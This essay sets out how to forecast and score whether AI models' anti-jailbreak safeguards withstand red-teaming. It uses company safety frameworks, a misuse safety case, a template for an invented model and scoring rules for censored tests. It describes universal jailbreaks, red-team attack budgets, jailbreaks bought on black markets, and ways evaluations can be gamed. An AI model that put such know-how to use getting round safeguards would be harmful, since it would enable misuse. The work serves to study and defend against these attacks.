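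Testers cannot check every permitted change to a picture. A CIFAR-10 picture contains 3,072 colour values, and if each can be set in 17 ways, there are about 10^3,780 possible versions. Testers therefore have to run an attack that searches for a version the program gets wrong. By 2021 researchers had largely agreed on AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank defences and lowers a defence's score if somebody demonstrates a stronger attack. Forecasters can therefore use a standard measurement instead of negotiating their own.

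The limit of 8 restricts only how far the picture may be altered. An attacker may study the program's weights and compute for a year, provided that no colour value changes by more than 8. A given program's robust accuracy is therefore a fixed number that doesn't depend on the attacker's effort, although perhaps nobody knows it exactly. More effort can bring the measured accuracy down towards that number.

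This works because a picture of a frog still shows a frog after each colour value changes by 8. Language has no agreed equivalent, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Attackers also have no reason to stay close to an original request, and may hide it in a story or spread it over 20 messages. A limit on how many characters may change would exclude most of the jailbreaks that people use. A forecaster could instead fix a list of permitted inputs, but would then be predicting resistance to a static attack.

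If a forecast doesn't limit the inputs, its outcome also depends on how much effort people spend searching. Suppose people on a public forecasting site are predicting whether anyone will jailbreak a model within a week of its release. The question sets a deadline but doesn't limit the attackers' effort, since anyone with an account can try. The answer will depend partly on how popular the model is and whether anyone offers a prize. If nobody publishes a jailbreak that week, the question resolves as No, even if a criminal found one on the first day and kept it secret.

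### Attackers in company policies and official codes

Developers also make predictions about safeguards when they promise that their protections will be good enough. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses these frameworks on 65 criteria, notes that new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. People outside the companies therefore have reason to care whether a given jailbreak would show that a company had broken its promise.

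The table compares how four documents describe the attacker: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4 (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), and UK AISI's principles for safeguard evaluation.

| Document | Description of the attacker | Would one break settle compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | "individual users and relatively small teams" | No: the standard is whether they become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe |
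| Anthropic, on novel weapons | "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" | No: they must be "unlikely to reliably jailbreak" the models |
| OpenAI | "novice" actors with a basic technical background, for biological and chemical threats | No: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | "adversarial pressure" | No: safeguards must be "sufficiently robust" |
| UK AISI | "the threat actors being considered" | Only if the developer has named them and set a limit |

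Anthropic comes closest to giving a budget, in a footnote defining the well-resourced teams that might build a novel weapon with the model's help. Its example is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The footnote doesn't specify how much of that money the team may spend on looking for a jailbreak.

For known kinds of weapon, the policy calls for a strong case that the safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent", but it doesn't define how long a jailbreak must work to count as sustained. One that worked for a month might count, though one that the company fixed after a day arguably would not. The policy's standards are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the one for known weapons but won't guarantee it against "continually adaptive attackers", who are the most likely to succeed.

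In its own plan, Anthropic makes a more testable promise, to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", but "initial" is ambiguous. A critic could take it to mean the prototype, which withstood over 3,000 hours of red-teaming but refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic could reply that it meant the first version it offered to customers. Even if they agreed on a version, they would still need a common test, because the prizes, questions and participants changed between Anthropic's bounties.

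An older edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set a heavier consequence for inadequate safeguards. It described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place, and that it justified the February 2026 rewrite by arguing that a developer who slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. A serious break of the safeguards would have raised the question of a pause under the old policy, but under the new one it would mainly affect the company's published risk assessment.

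The attacker a standard covers can also change between versions. The version history from Anthropic (2026) shows that the security standard for protecting model weights at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In May 2025 the company extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders. A theft by a skilled employee acting alone could therefore have counted as a failure of the standard before the change but not after it. The company has issued four more versions since the rewrite of February 2026, so anyone predicting compliance has to state which version they mean.

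A separate goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in the company's bug bounties combined. The company reports reaching the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters between April and September. Comparing two attackers on the same filters avoids converting machine effort into human hours. But the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and the company judged this itself. A forecaster would want to know beforehand how to weigh, for example, one universal jailbreak against ten partial ones.

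OpenAI's framework describes the novice who might use a model to make a known biological or chemical threat. As in Anthropic's footnote, someone else could find the jailbreak that the novice uses. The UK AI Security Institute's discovery of a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours is evidence about whether such safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the framework sets no threshold in hours that would make it a violation. The European code mentions jailbreaks and fine-tuning as examples of adversarial pressure and takes account of how a developer releases its model. The code is stricter about the theft of weights, where each developer must specify which threat actors its security is meant to stop.

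UK AISI shows how to turn a usage rule into a requirement that a test can check. If a company forbids users to carry out malicious cyberattacks with its model, the corresponding requirement is that the safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so. Read literally, this requirement is violated if even one user succeeds, so no developer could meet it for long. Naming the threat actors makes it achievable, and specifying a limit of 50 hours and $5,000 avoids the arguments that a description like "criminals with moderate resources" would allow.

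Vague wording may well be better for managing risk, where judgement has to keep up with events. A company that promised to withstand 100 hours of expert attack might concentrate on passing that test and neglect attacks that take 101 hours, and the right number could be out of date within months. Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in detail now which evaluations and protections will be needed. It would rather have developers make a strong argument for safety and let independent bodies judge it. But if two people disagree about whether the argument was strong enough, they cannot settle the matter by pointing to a successful attack.

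### Turning red-team hours into an estimate of risk

Stating an attacker's effort in hours is useful to a developer only if it helps them estimate the harm that might follow. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, presents one for a hypothetical company whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and a serious attempt as one that takes more than two weeks.

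The company first gives a red team a set of harmful requests that represents what such a novice would need. It records how long each red-teamer takes to get the first answer, the second and so on. These times produce a curve, E(r), which shows the total time spent evading the safeguards to get r answers. Account bans would interrupt the test, so the company lets the red-teamers continue and adds a time penalty whenever they would have been banned. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which determines the size of the penalty.

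The next step estimates how much this delay would reduce a novice's chance of success. Let Q be the number of harmful requests that a novice would make per day to a model without safeguards. Reaching r answers then takes r/Q days, and with safeguards it takes E(r) days longer. Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice is equally likely to succeed after the same number of answers:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

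Here p is the probability of success after a given time, with or without safeguards. The company then asks experts how many attempts people make per year, how much damage a success would do and how long people persist before giving up. The risk is

risk = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

where the average runs over how long different people persist. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the risk that the model adds.

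Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of causing the harm after getting 100 answers, and no chance before that. At five answers a day, this takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 if evading them adds 40 days. Suppose also that two people make an attempt each year, that half of all attempts last at least 20 days and that only a tenth last 60. The safeguards then reduce the expected number of successes from 0.05 a year (2 × 0.5 × 0.05) to 0.01 (2 × 0.1 × 0.05). They can still be broken, but they prevent four-fifths of the expected harm because most people give up first.

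A universal jailbreak changes the shape of the curve because, once an attacker has found one, each further answer takes almost no extra time. Cunningham and colleagues reported that participants took an average of 27 hours to find one that worked against Anthropic's older filters. At eight hours a day, that is less than four days, so the novice in the example would finish after about 24 days instead of 20. Few people prepared to work for 20 days would give up because of four more. Unless bans added a lot of time, the estimated risk would be nearly as high as without safeguards, even though 27 hours sounds like a considerable obstacle.

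The estimate depends on whether the red team's hours can stand in for a novice's. Clymer and colleagues assume that the average red-teamer is more competent than an individual novice, and has at least the same resources and a strong incentive to succeed. If so, a novice would need at least as long as the red team, and the estimate is conservative. The hypothetical company supports this assumption by hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and paying them large sums when they succeed.

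The assumption is plausible for a novice working alone, but a novice can also use a jailbreak that somebody else found. The time needed then depends on the best attacker willing to share, who may be much better than the average red-teamer. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after release. Its members search the internet for jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets with the money a novice would have. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the company has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was soon enough.

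The equation also assumes that safeguards only slow novices down. It treats them as making the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and as gaining nothing from asking for more answers in a day. A real user might skip the requests that the filters block most reliably and look up those answers elsewhere, which would make the delay shorter than the one calculated from the red team's curve. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can choose the figures cautiously enough to compensate. They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

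In this kind of safety case, a break is used to revise the estimated risk up or down. The company's claim fails only if the expected harm exceeds the limit it set beforehand, so the claim might hold after a jailbreak that takes 300 hours to find but fail after one that takes three. The method works only if causing the harm requires many answers over days or weeks. If a handful were enough, a user could finish before the company noticed the jailbreak, and Clymer and colleagues do not solve that case.

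## Writing the prediction and scoring the result

After a jailbreak, a developer can revise the risk estimate in its safety case, but whoever scores a prediction has to decide whether it came true. Two people who disagree about a model should be able to use the template below to record the same result from the same test. This is a narrower purpose than that of UK AISI's published template, which lists questions for developers who are evaluating safeguards.

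### A prediction about an invented model

Suppose a company will release a model called Alder 2 in March 2027. In January, a forecaster fills in ten entries to predict whether its safeguards against chemical weapons will hold.

| Entry | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Alder 2 will not give detailed help with making chemical weapons. |
| Model and safeguards | The version released in March 2027, at its highest reasoning setting, with all its filters and the software that connects them. |
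| Requests | 20 requests by outside chemists. The developer does not see them before the test. |
| Attacker specification | Five people who have each found a universal jailbreak in a leading model. Up to 1,000 hours of work in total. For each hour worked, up to 1,000 attempts and $50 for computing and other models. Free use of Alder 2, with any number of turns, restarts and branches. They know what the developer has published about the filters, and may adapt and use any attack known on the day. No access to weights. No account bans, but a log of each ban that an ordinary user would have received. |
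| Judge | Two chemists, who do not know which system wrote an answer. A third decides if they disagree. The attackers submit answers as a set, and each rejected set adds two hours to their total. |
| Success criterion | One jailbreak, with only the request changed, gets passing answers to at least 15 of the 20 requests. An answer passes if it covers half of a checklist drawn from an unguarded version's answers. |
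| Stopping rule | The first break or 1,000 hours, whichever comes first. |
| Who attacks and who pays | An outside testing organisation picks the team. The developer deposits the money before release. Attackers earn a wage, plus a bonus for a break that shrinks as the hours pass. |
| Deadline | The test starts within 30 days of release and ends by 31 December 2027. |
| What voids the test | The team has not first broken a control system within 100 hours, somebody leaks the requests, or an attacker has bet on the result. |

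The reasoning setting matters because models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. *AI Security Leaderboard* screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 at a high one. The difference doesn't weaken the comparison, because it favoured Gemini and Grok, the two models that broke. But in a prediction about one model, people would dispute whether a jailbreak that works only at the medium setting counts against the prediction.

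The limits on attempts and spending rise with the hours allowed. The team may spend $500 in the first 10 hours and $50,000 in 1,000 hours. If it could spend the full $50,000 from the start, nobody could tell whether a break at hour 9 had taken nine hours of work or $50,000 of computing. The forecaster also has to specify how attackers may arrange their attempts. Nguyen and colleagues limited two attacks to five responses per request, which reduced one of them from five separate searches to one. That attack went from 32 percentage points ahead of the other to 50 points behind.

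Attackers learn something each time the chemists accept or reject their answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes three ways to handle this. The most realistic is to penalise every wrong submission heavily, since a criminal who followed a wrong recipe would lose time. Testers can also allow submissions without a penalty but limit their rate, such as to one every five minutes, or tell attackers the right answers beforehand, which is the hardest test for the model. The two-hour penalty for Alder 2 is a mild version of the heavy penalty.

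Two quick checks should come before the attack. The first is to send each request to Alder 2 ten times in plain words, as FAR.AI did with its own requests, to confirm that the model refuses without a jailbreak. The second is to send the requests to the unguarded version to confirm that it can answer them. If it can't, no jailbreak could succeed, and a failed attack would show only that the model lacks the chemistry knowledge to answer.

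The last entry in the table needs care, because whoever is losing will look for a way to void the test. If any change to the filters voided it, the developer could change them as soon as the attackers came close. The list of voiding conditions therefore excludes filter changes. If the developer changes the filters or ends the test early, the scorer marks the developer's forecast as if a break had occurred and leaves the unresolved questions out of everyone else's score.

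### Probabilities at several budgets

The forecaster now gives a 20% chance of a break within 10 expert hours, 50% within 100 and 90% within 1,000. The probability can't fall as the budget grows, because a break within 10 hours is also a break within 100. The 90% isn't especially pessimistic, given that the UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

A common way to score a probability is the squared error, also called the Brier score:

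squared error = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose the team breaks Alder 2 at hour 40. The table compares the forecaster with a more optimistic rival.

| Question | Result | Forecaster | Squared error | Rival | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break within 10 hours? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Break within 100 hours? | Yes | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.64 |
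| Break within 1,000 hours? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.10 | | 0.27 |

The forecaster wins comfortably, and the rival scores slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would give. But if the only question had been about the 10-hour budget, the rival would have won, so the choice of budget would have decided the winner.

The squared error also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but reports p, the error they should expect is

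q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The score gives a developer that privately believes 30% no reason to report 5%, though the developer may still do so if it values good publicity more than a good score.

The three errors all come from one break, so they aren't three independent tests of the forecaster. Telling skill from luck takes forecasts about many models. The choice of budgets also gives some parts of the forecast more weight than others. Adding questions at 20, 30 and 50 hours would make the score depend mostly on early breaks. Adding up the squared error at every hour would instead make the stretch from 100 to 1,000 hours count ten times as much as the stretch from 10 to 100. Budgets that grow by a factor of ten are a reasonable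 compromise when nobody knows even roughly how long a break will take.

Some researchers summarise the relation between effort and success in one number. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tests AI agents in long conversations, records how many attack strategies a tester tries before the first jailbreak of each request. It plots the share of requests broken so far against the number of strategies and measures the area under the curve, which is larger when jailbreaks come earlier. The area is useful for ranking models but doesn't show the shape of the curve. If half the requests break at the first of ten strategies and the rest never do, the area is 5. It is also 5 if nothing breaks until the sixth strategy and then everything does. An attacker who tries only three strategies would break half the requests in the first case and none in the second. Separate probabilities at three and ten strategies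 would show this difference.

### When testing stops early

Suppose the testing organisation runs out of money at hour 40 and the team hasn't found a break. The 10-hour question resolves as No, and the forecaster's squared error on it is 0.04. The other two questions stay open. Scoring them as No would give the forecaster squared errors of 0.25 and 0.81 for outcomes that nobody observed.

The 40 clean hours still contain some information, since they are less surprising to someone who expected a late break. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, recover it by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the test. Let F(h) be the forecast probability of a break by hour h, and f(h) the corresponding probability density. The score is

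−ln f(t) if a break comes at hour t

−ln(1 − F(c)) if the test ends at hour c without a break

The second line is the censored likelihood, the probability the forecaster gave to a clean record up to hour c. It does not depend on what would have happened afterwards.

The forecaster gave no probability for hour 40, so the rules need a method for estimating it. One method is to draw straight lines between the probabilities at the stated budgets, with hours on a logarithmic scale. This puts the chance of a break by hour 40 at 38% for the forecaster and 14% for the rival, which leaves 62% and 86% for the clean record. Their scores are 0.48 and 0.15, where lower is better. The rival's lead is small because the clean record was only 1.4 times as probable under the rival's forecast. A break between hours 10 and 100 would have been twice as probable under the forecaster's.

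*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) considers forecasts that give probabilities only for intervals, such as 10 to 100 hours. If testing stops inside an interval, the correct score depends on how likely a break was in the rest of that interval. Calculating this would require the true distribution, which nobody has, so the method of estimating that likelihood has to be fixed before the test. Stopping tests only at the stated budgets is simpler.

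#### Why the test stopped

The censored likelihood assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to when the break would have come. Stopping because the attackers are getting close violates this assumption, while running out of money because of a budget cut elsewhere does not.

In a hypothetical group of ten models, five would break at hour 50 and five would last all 1,000 hours. The developers end a test at hour 40 whenever they see the attackers making progress, which happens with exactly the five weak models. The public record then shows ten tests and no breaks. A forecaster who correctly gave each model a 50% chance of breaking at hour 50 loses 0.69 points on each of the five completed tests. Another, who gave all ten models no chance of breaking, gets a perfect score. The scoring formula works correctly, but the developers' early stopping makes the record misleading. Attackers who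 give up when they are making no progress cause the opposite error, because the tests that end early are then those of the strongest models.

Leaving unresolved questions out of the score also biases it, even when tests stop for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour. Suppose 100 models face a 100-hour test, and 40 of them break at hour 20. Half of the remaining 60 tests lose their funding at hour 50, and the other 30 reach hour 100 without a break. The resolved questions then include 40 breaks and 30 survivals, so the rate of breaks looks like 57% when it is really 40%, because every early break is recorded but half of the survivals are not. One of the scores that Jonkers and colleagues derive corrects this by weighting each early break by the chance that its test would have continued to hour 100. Here that chance is one half, so the 40 breaks count as 20 against 30 survivals, and the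 rate is again 40%.

To use these weights, the scorer has to know how likely a test was to continue, which may vary from model to model. If tests of expensive models tend to end sooner, using the same weight for every model is wrong. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) simulated this kind of problem and reports that a false forecast got a better weighted squared error than the true one. The stopping rule for Alder 2 avoids most of this problem, because the test runs to 1,000 hours unless the team finds a break first.

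### Old attacks, cheaper attacks, patches and bans

The entries for Alder 2 settle four questions on which sensible people disagree.

The first question is whether attackers may use methods that nobody knew when the forecaster made the prediction. There is a good case for allowing only known methods. The forecast then concerns the model alone, and can't fail because somebody later publishes a clever attack. A forecast that Anthropic's classifiers would hold could have failed in that way when the $330 attack appeared. But a fixed list also tells the developer what to prepare for. FAR.AI adapts published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because it expects companies to have patched the exact versions in circulation. A fixed list also excludes newer methods, which criminals will use if they work.

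A prediction can't fully restrict human attackers to the methods known in January, because experts can't forget what they have learned since. The prediction about Alder 2 therefore allows any attack known on the day of the test. With attack software, a testing organisation can save a copy in January, keep it secret from the developer, and run both that copy and the current version after the model's release. If only the current version succeeds, the attacks have improved. Predictions about a public leaderboard also need to name the version of the test, because FAR.AI plans to revise its attacks and its Minimal Standard periodically. "Will pass FAR.AI's test in 2027" could refer to Version 1.0 or to its successor.

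A fixed number of dollars raises a similar problem. Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents and has a one in 500,000 chance of a break. An attacker with $5,000 can make 250,000 attempts and has a 39% chance of succeeding. If the price halves, the same $5,000 buys twice as many attempts and the chance rises to 63%. The price cut alone would turn a forecast of "probably no break" from likely right to likely wrong. A developer could also make its model look more secure by charging more. FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 is proportional to the price per attempt, so it would double if the price did.

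A cheaper attack is more dangerous, and dollars are still the right unit for estimating what a criminal can afford, but attempts are better for comparing two models. The entry for Alder 2 limits the number of attempts on the model itself, so the model's price doesn't matter, and limits all other spending in dollars at the prices of the day.

The third disagreement is about whether the developer may patch its safeguards during the test. A real company patches its filters, so a test that forbids this makes the service look weaker than it is. But a forecast about a system that changes every day is hard to score, as the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5 showed. In a test, the developer also knows which accounts belong to the attackers and can study their near misses more closely than it would a stranger's. Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer learn from the red team's queries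 only through its ordinary patching process, so that the safeguards don't become specialised in stopping that team.

Freezing the filters is the cleaner choice for a prediction about the first break. A second prediction can cover the speed of repairs, such as "a reported jailbreak will stop working within seven days". Testers may find too few jailbreaks to measure that, so Clymer and colleagues suggest making variations of each one and giving these to different red-teamers, which produces several trials of the patching process from each jailbreak.

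Account bans cause the last of these disputes. Developers often switch off enforcement for testers, who could otherwise spend the week opening new accounts. OpenAI did this selectively for UK AISI so that UK AISI's team could probe parts of the system separately. The measured time is then shorter than an ordinary criminal would need. If the testers log each time they would have been banned, they can report both the measured time and a time adjusted for bans. Suppose the team breaks Alder 2 at hour 40 after 15 would-be bans, and a separate team has found that getting a new account takes five hours. The adjusted time is 40 + 15 × 5 = 115 hours, so the answer to the 100-hour question changes from Yes to No. The rival gave Yes a 20% chance, so the rival's squared error would fall from 0.64 to 0.04.

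The forecaster has to choose beforehand whether to measure attacker effort in unadjusted hours or in hours adjusted for bans. The prediction about Alder 2 uses unadjusted hours, which suits a question about filters. But attackers who know that bans don't count will be careless about getting banned, so the adjusted figure will overstate the effort a careful criminal would need. Clymer and colleagues avoid this by using adjusted hours as the official measure, which gives red-teamers a reason to avoid bans.

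### Weak attackers and empty budgets

A developer can easily get a good record by choosing an attack budget so small that almost any model would pass, or by hiring people who are bad at jailbreaking.

Suppose an old system breaks once per 25 expert hours on average. It has a 96% chance of surviving a one-hour test, so an hour without a break is almost no evidence that Alder 2 is any better. It has only a 2% chance of surviving 100 hours. Yet a developer that predicts a 2% chance of a break within one hour, and turns out to be right, has a squared error of 0.0004, which looks very good. Comparing the developer with a reference forecast based on older systems corrects this impression. Anybody could have predicted 4% and scored 0.0016, so the developer's advantage is negligible. Requiring forecasts at budgets chosen by an outsider works even better, because the developer then can't avoid making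 a forecast for 1,000 hours.

Attackers who do poor work are harder to detect. UK AISI recommends having third parties either gather the evidence or assess it, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But if the developer chooses and pays the third party, there is still a conflict, because developers may avoid hiring firms that break models quickly. So the developer of Alder 2 deposits the money in advance and somebody else picks the team. Clymer and colleagues also rule out red-teamers who own shares in the company, because they would gain from a release.

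Requiring the team to prove it has spent its budget is of limited help. The developer's servers record every attempt, and attackers can keep timesheets, but a bored team can fill 1,000 hours with small variations on one idea. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the attempts and count the distinct ideas. This exposes a team that made little real effort, though it can't show whether a better team would have had better ideas.

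A large enough prize gives attackers a reason to think hard. A specialist who sees a 5% chance of winning $20,000 with 40 hours of work would earn $1,000 on average, or $25 an hour, and most specialists can earn more elsewhere. If nobody claims the prize, it may be because no skilled attacker tried. Clymer and colleagues also suggest dropping contractors who perform much worse than the rest. For Alder 2, this would have to happen before the timed attack begins, because dropping people partway through would change the attacker specification.

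Money can also give attackers a reason to delay reporting a break. An attacker who has bet on "no break within 100 hours" and finds one at hour 95 can wait until after hour 100 to report it. The ban on betting and the shrinking bonus are meant to prevent this.

### The control run

A control run tests directly whether the team could have broken anything, which none of these remedies does. The same attackers try a system that others have already broken. If they fail, their failure against Alder 2 is only weak evidence that its safe behaviour will hold.

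FAR.AI's leaderboard contains something close to a control run, though it wasn't designed as one. The attacks that failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they were capable of breaking a leading model. The results are less reassuring for biology, where the 1,000 random attacks produced no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. Better evidence that the toolkit can work in biology comes from the older Grok 4.3, where the expert's attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks.

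A good control system has real filters and a weakness that another expert team found and never published. A "helpful-only" model, like the versions OpenAI gave UK AISI with some of the guardrails removed, is useful for checking the requests and the judge, but it barely tests the attackers because they have hardly anything to get past. A system that falls to a published jailbreak, like the one Davies and his team broke in 10 minutes, isn't much better, since it would mostly test whether attackers already know the jailbreak.

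The control run should come before the main test. If a testing organisation ran it only after clean results, it would discard the clean results of weak teams but keep any breaks they found by luck, which would make models look weaker than they are. Running it first also lets the organisation replace a team that fails. But attackers get practice from the control, so it shouldn't be the direct predecessor of the system they will attack next.

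A single control can still let weak teams through. If a competent team needs 25 hours on average to break the control and a weak team needs 250, the competent team has a 98% chance of breaking it within 100 hours and the weak team has a 33% chance. With two independent controls, the chances of breaking both are 96% and 11%. The second control takes up to 100 more hours and removes two-thirds of the weak teams that got past the first, which seems worthwhile in a 1,000-hour test. Neither control can detect a team that qualifies honestly and then stops trying.

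Testers can also use the control to compare results from different teams. They can divide the hours needed to break Alder 2 by the hours needed to break the control, much as Miah and colleagues did with costs. A team that breaks the control in 20 hours and Alder 2 in 400 gets a ratio of 20, and so does a slower team that takes 60 and 1,200. The ratio removes the difference in skill if the slower team is slower by the same factor on both systems. However, it is very imprecise when based on only one break of each system. If breaks come at constant average rates, an observed ratio of 20 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 780. Testers would need several breaks of both systems to say with confidence that Alder 2 was even twice as hard to break as the control.

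### Attackers who respect no budget

The prediction measures how well Alder 2 resists 1,000 hours of attacker effort, not whether anyone will ever misuse it. The objection that criminals won't stop at that limit is correct, but it doesn't invalidate the prediction. Working out how many people can and will put in that much effort, or more, requires a separate estimate.

Suppose somebody estimates that in the first year 100 people will each spend 10 hours trying to break Alder 2, ten will spend 100 hours and one will spend 1,000. Assume, generously, that they are as skilled as the test team and don't share what they find. With the forecaster's probabilities, the expected number of successes is

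100 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 = 25.9

Most of the expected successes come from the smallest budget, although each person there will probably fail. The actual number could also be far from the average. If the forecaster is mainly unsure about the model's strength rather than each attacker's luck, there is a 20% chance that all 111 people succeed, a 30% chance that 11 do, a 40% chance that only the most persistent one does and a 10% chance that nobody does. A single published jailbreak would make the number much higher in every case except the last.

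Keeping the two estimates separate makes mistakes easier to trace. If 2,000 people break Alder 2 in its first year, the forecaster may have been too optimistic about the safeguards, or 10,000 people may have tried instead of 111. A test at 10, 100 and 1,000 hours can help show which mistake occurred. If the forecaster had predicted only that misuse would be rare, both mistakes would look the same.
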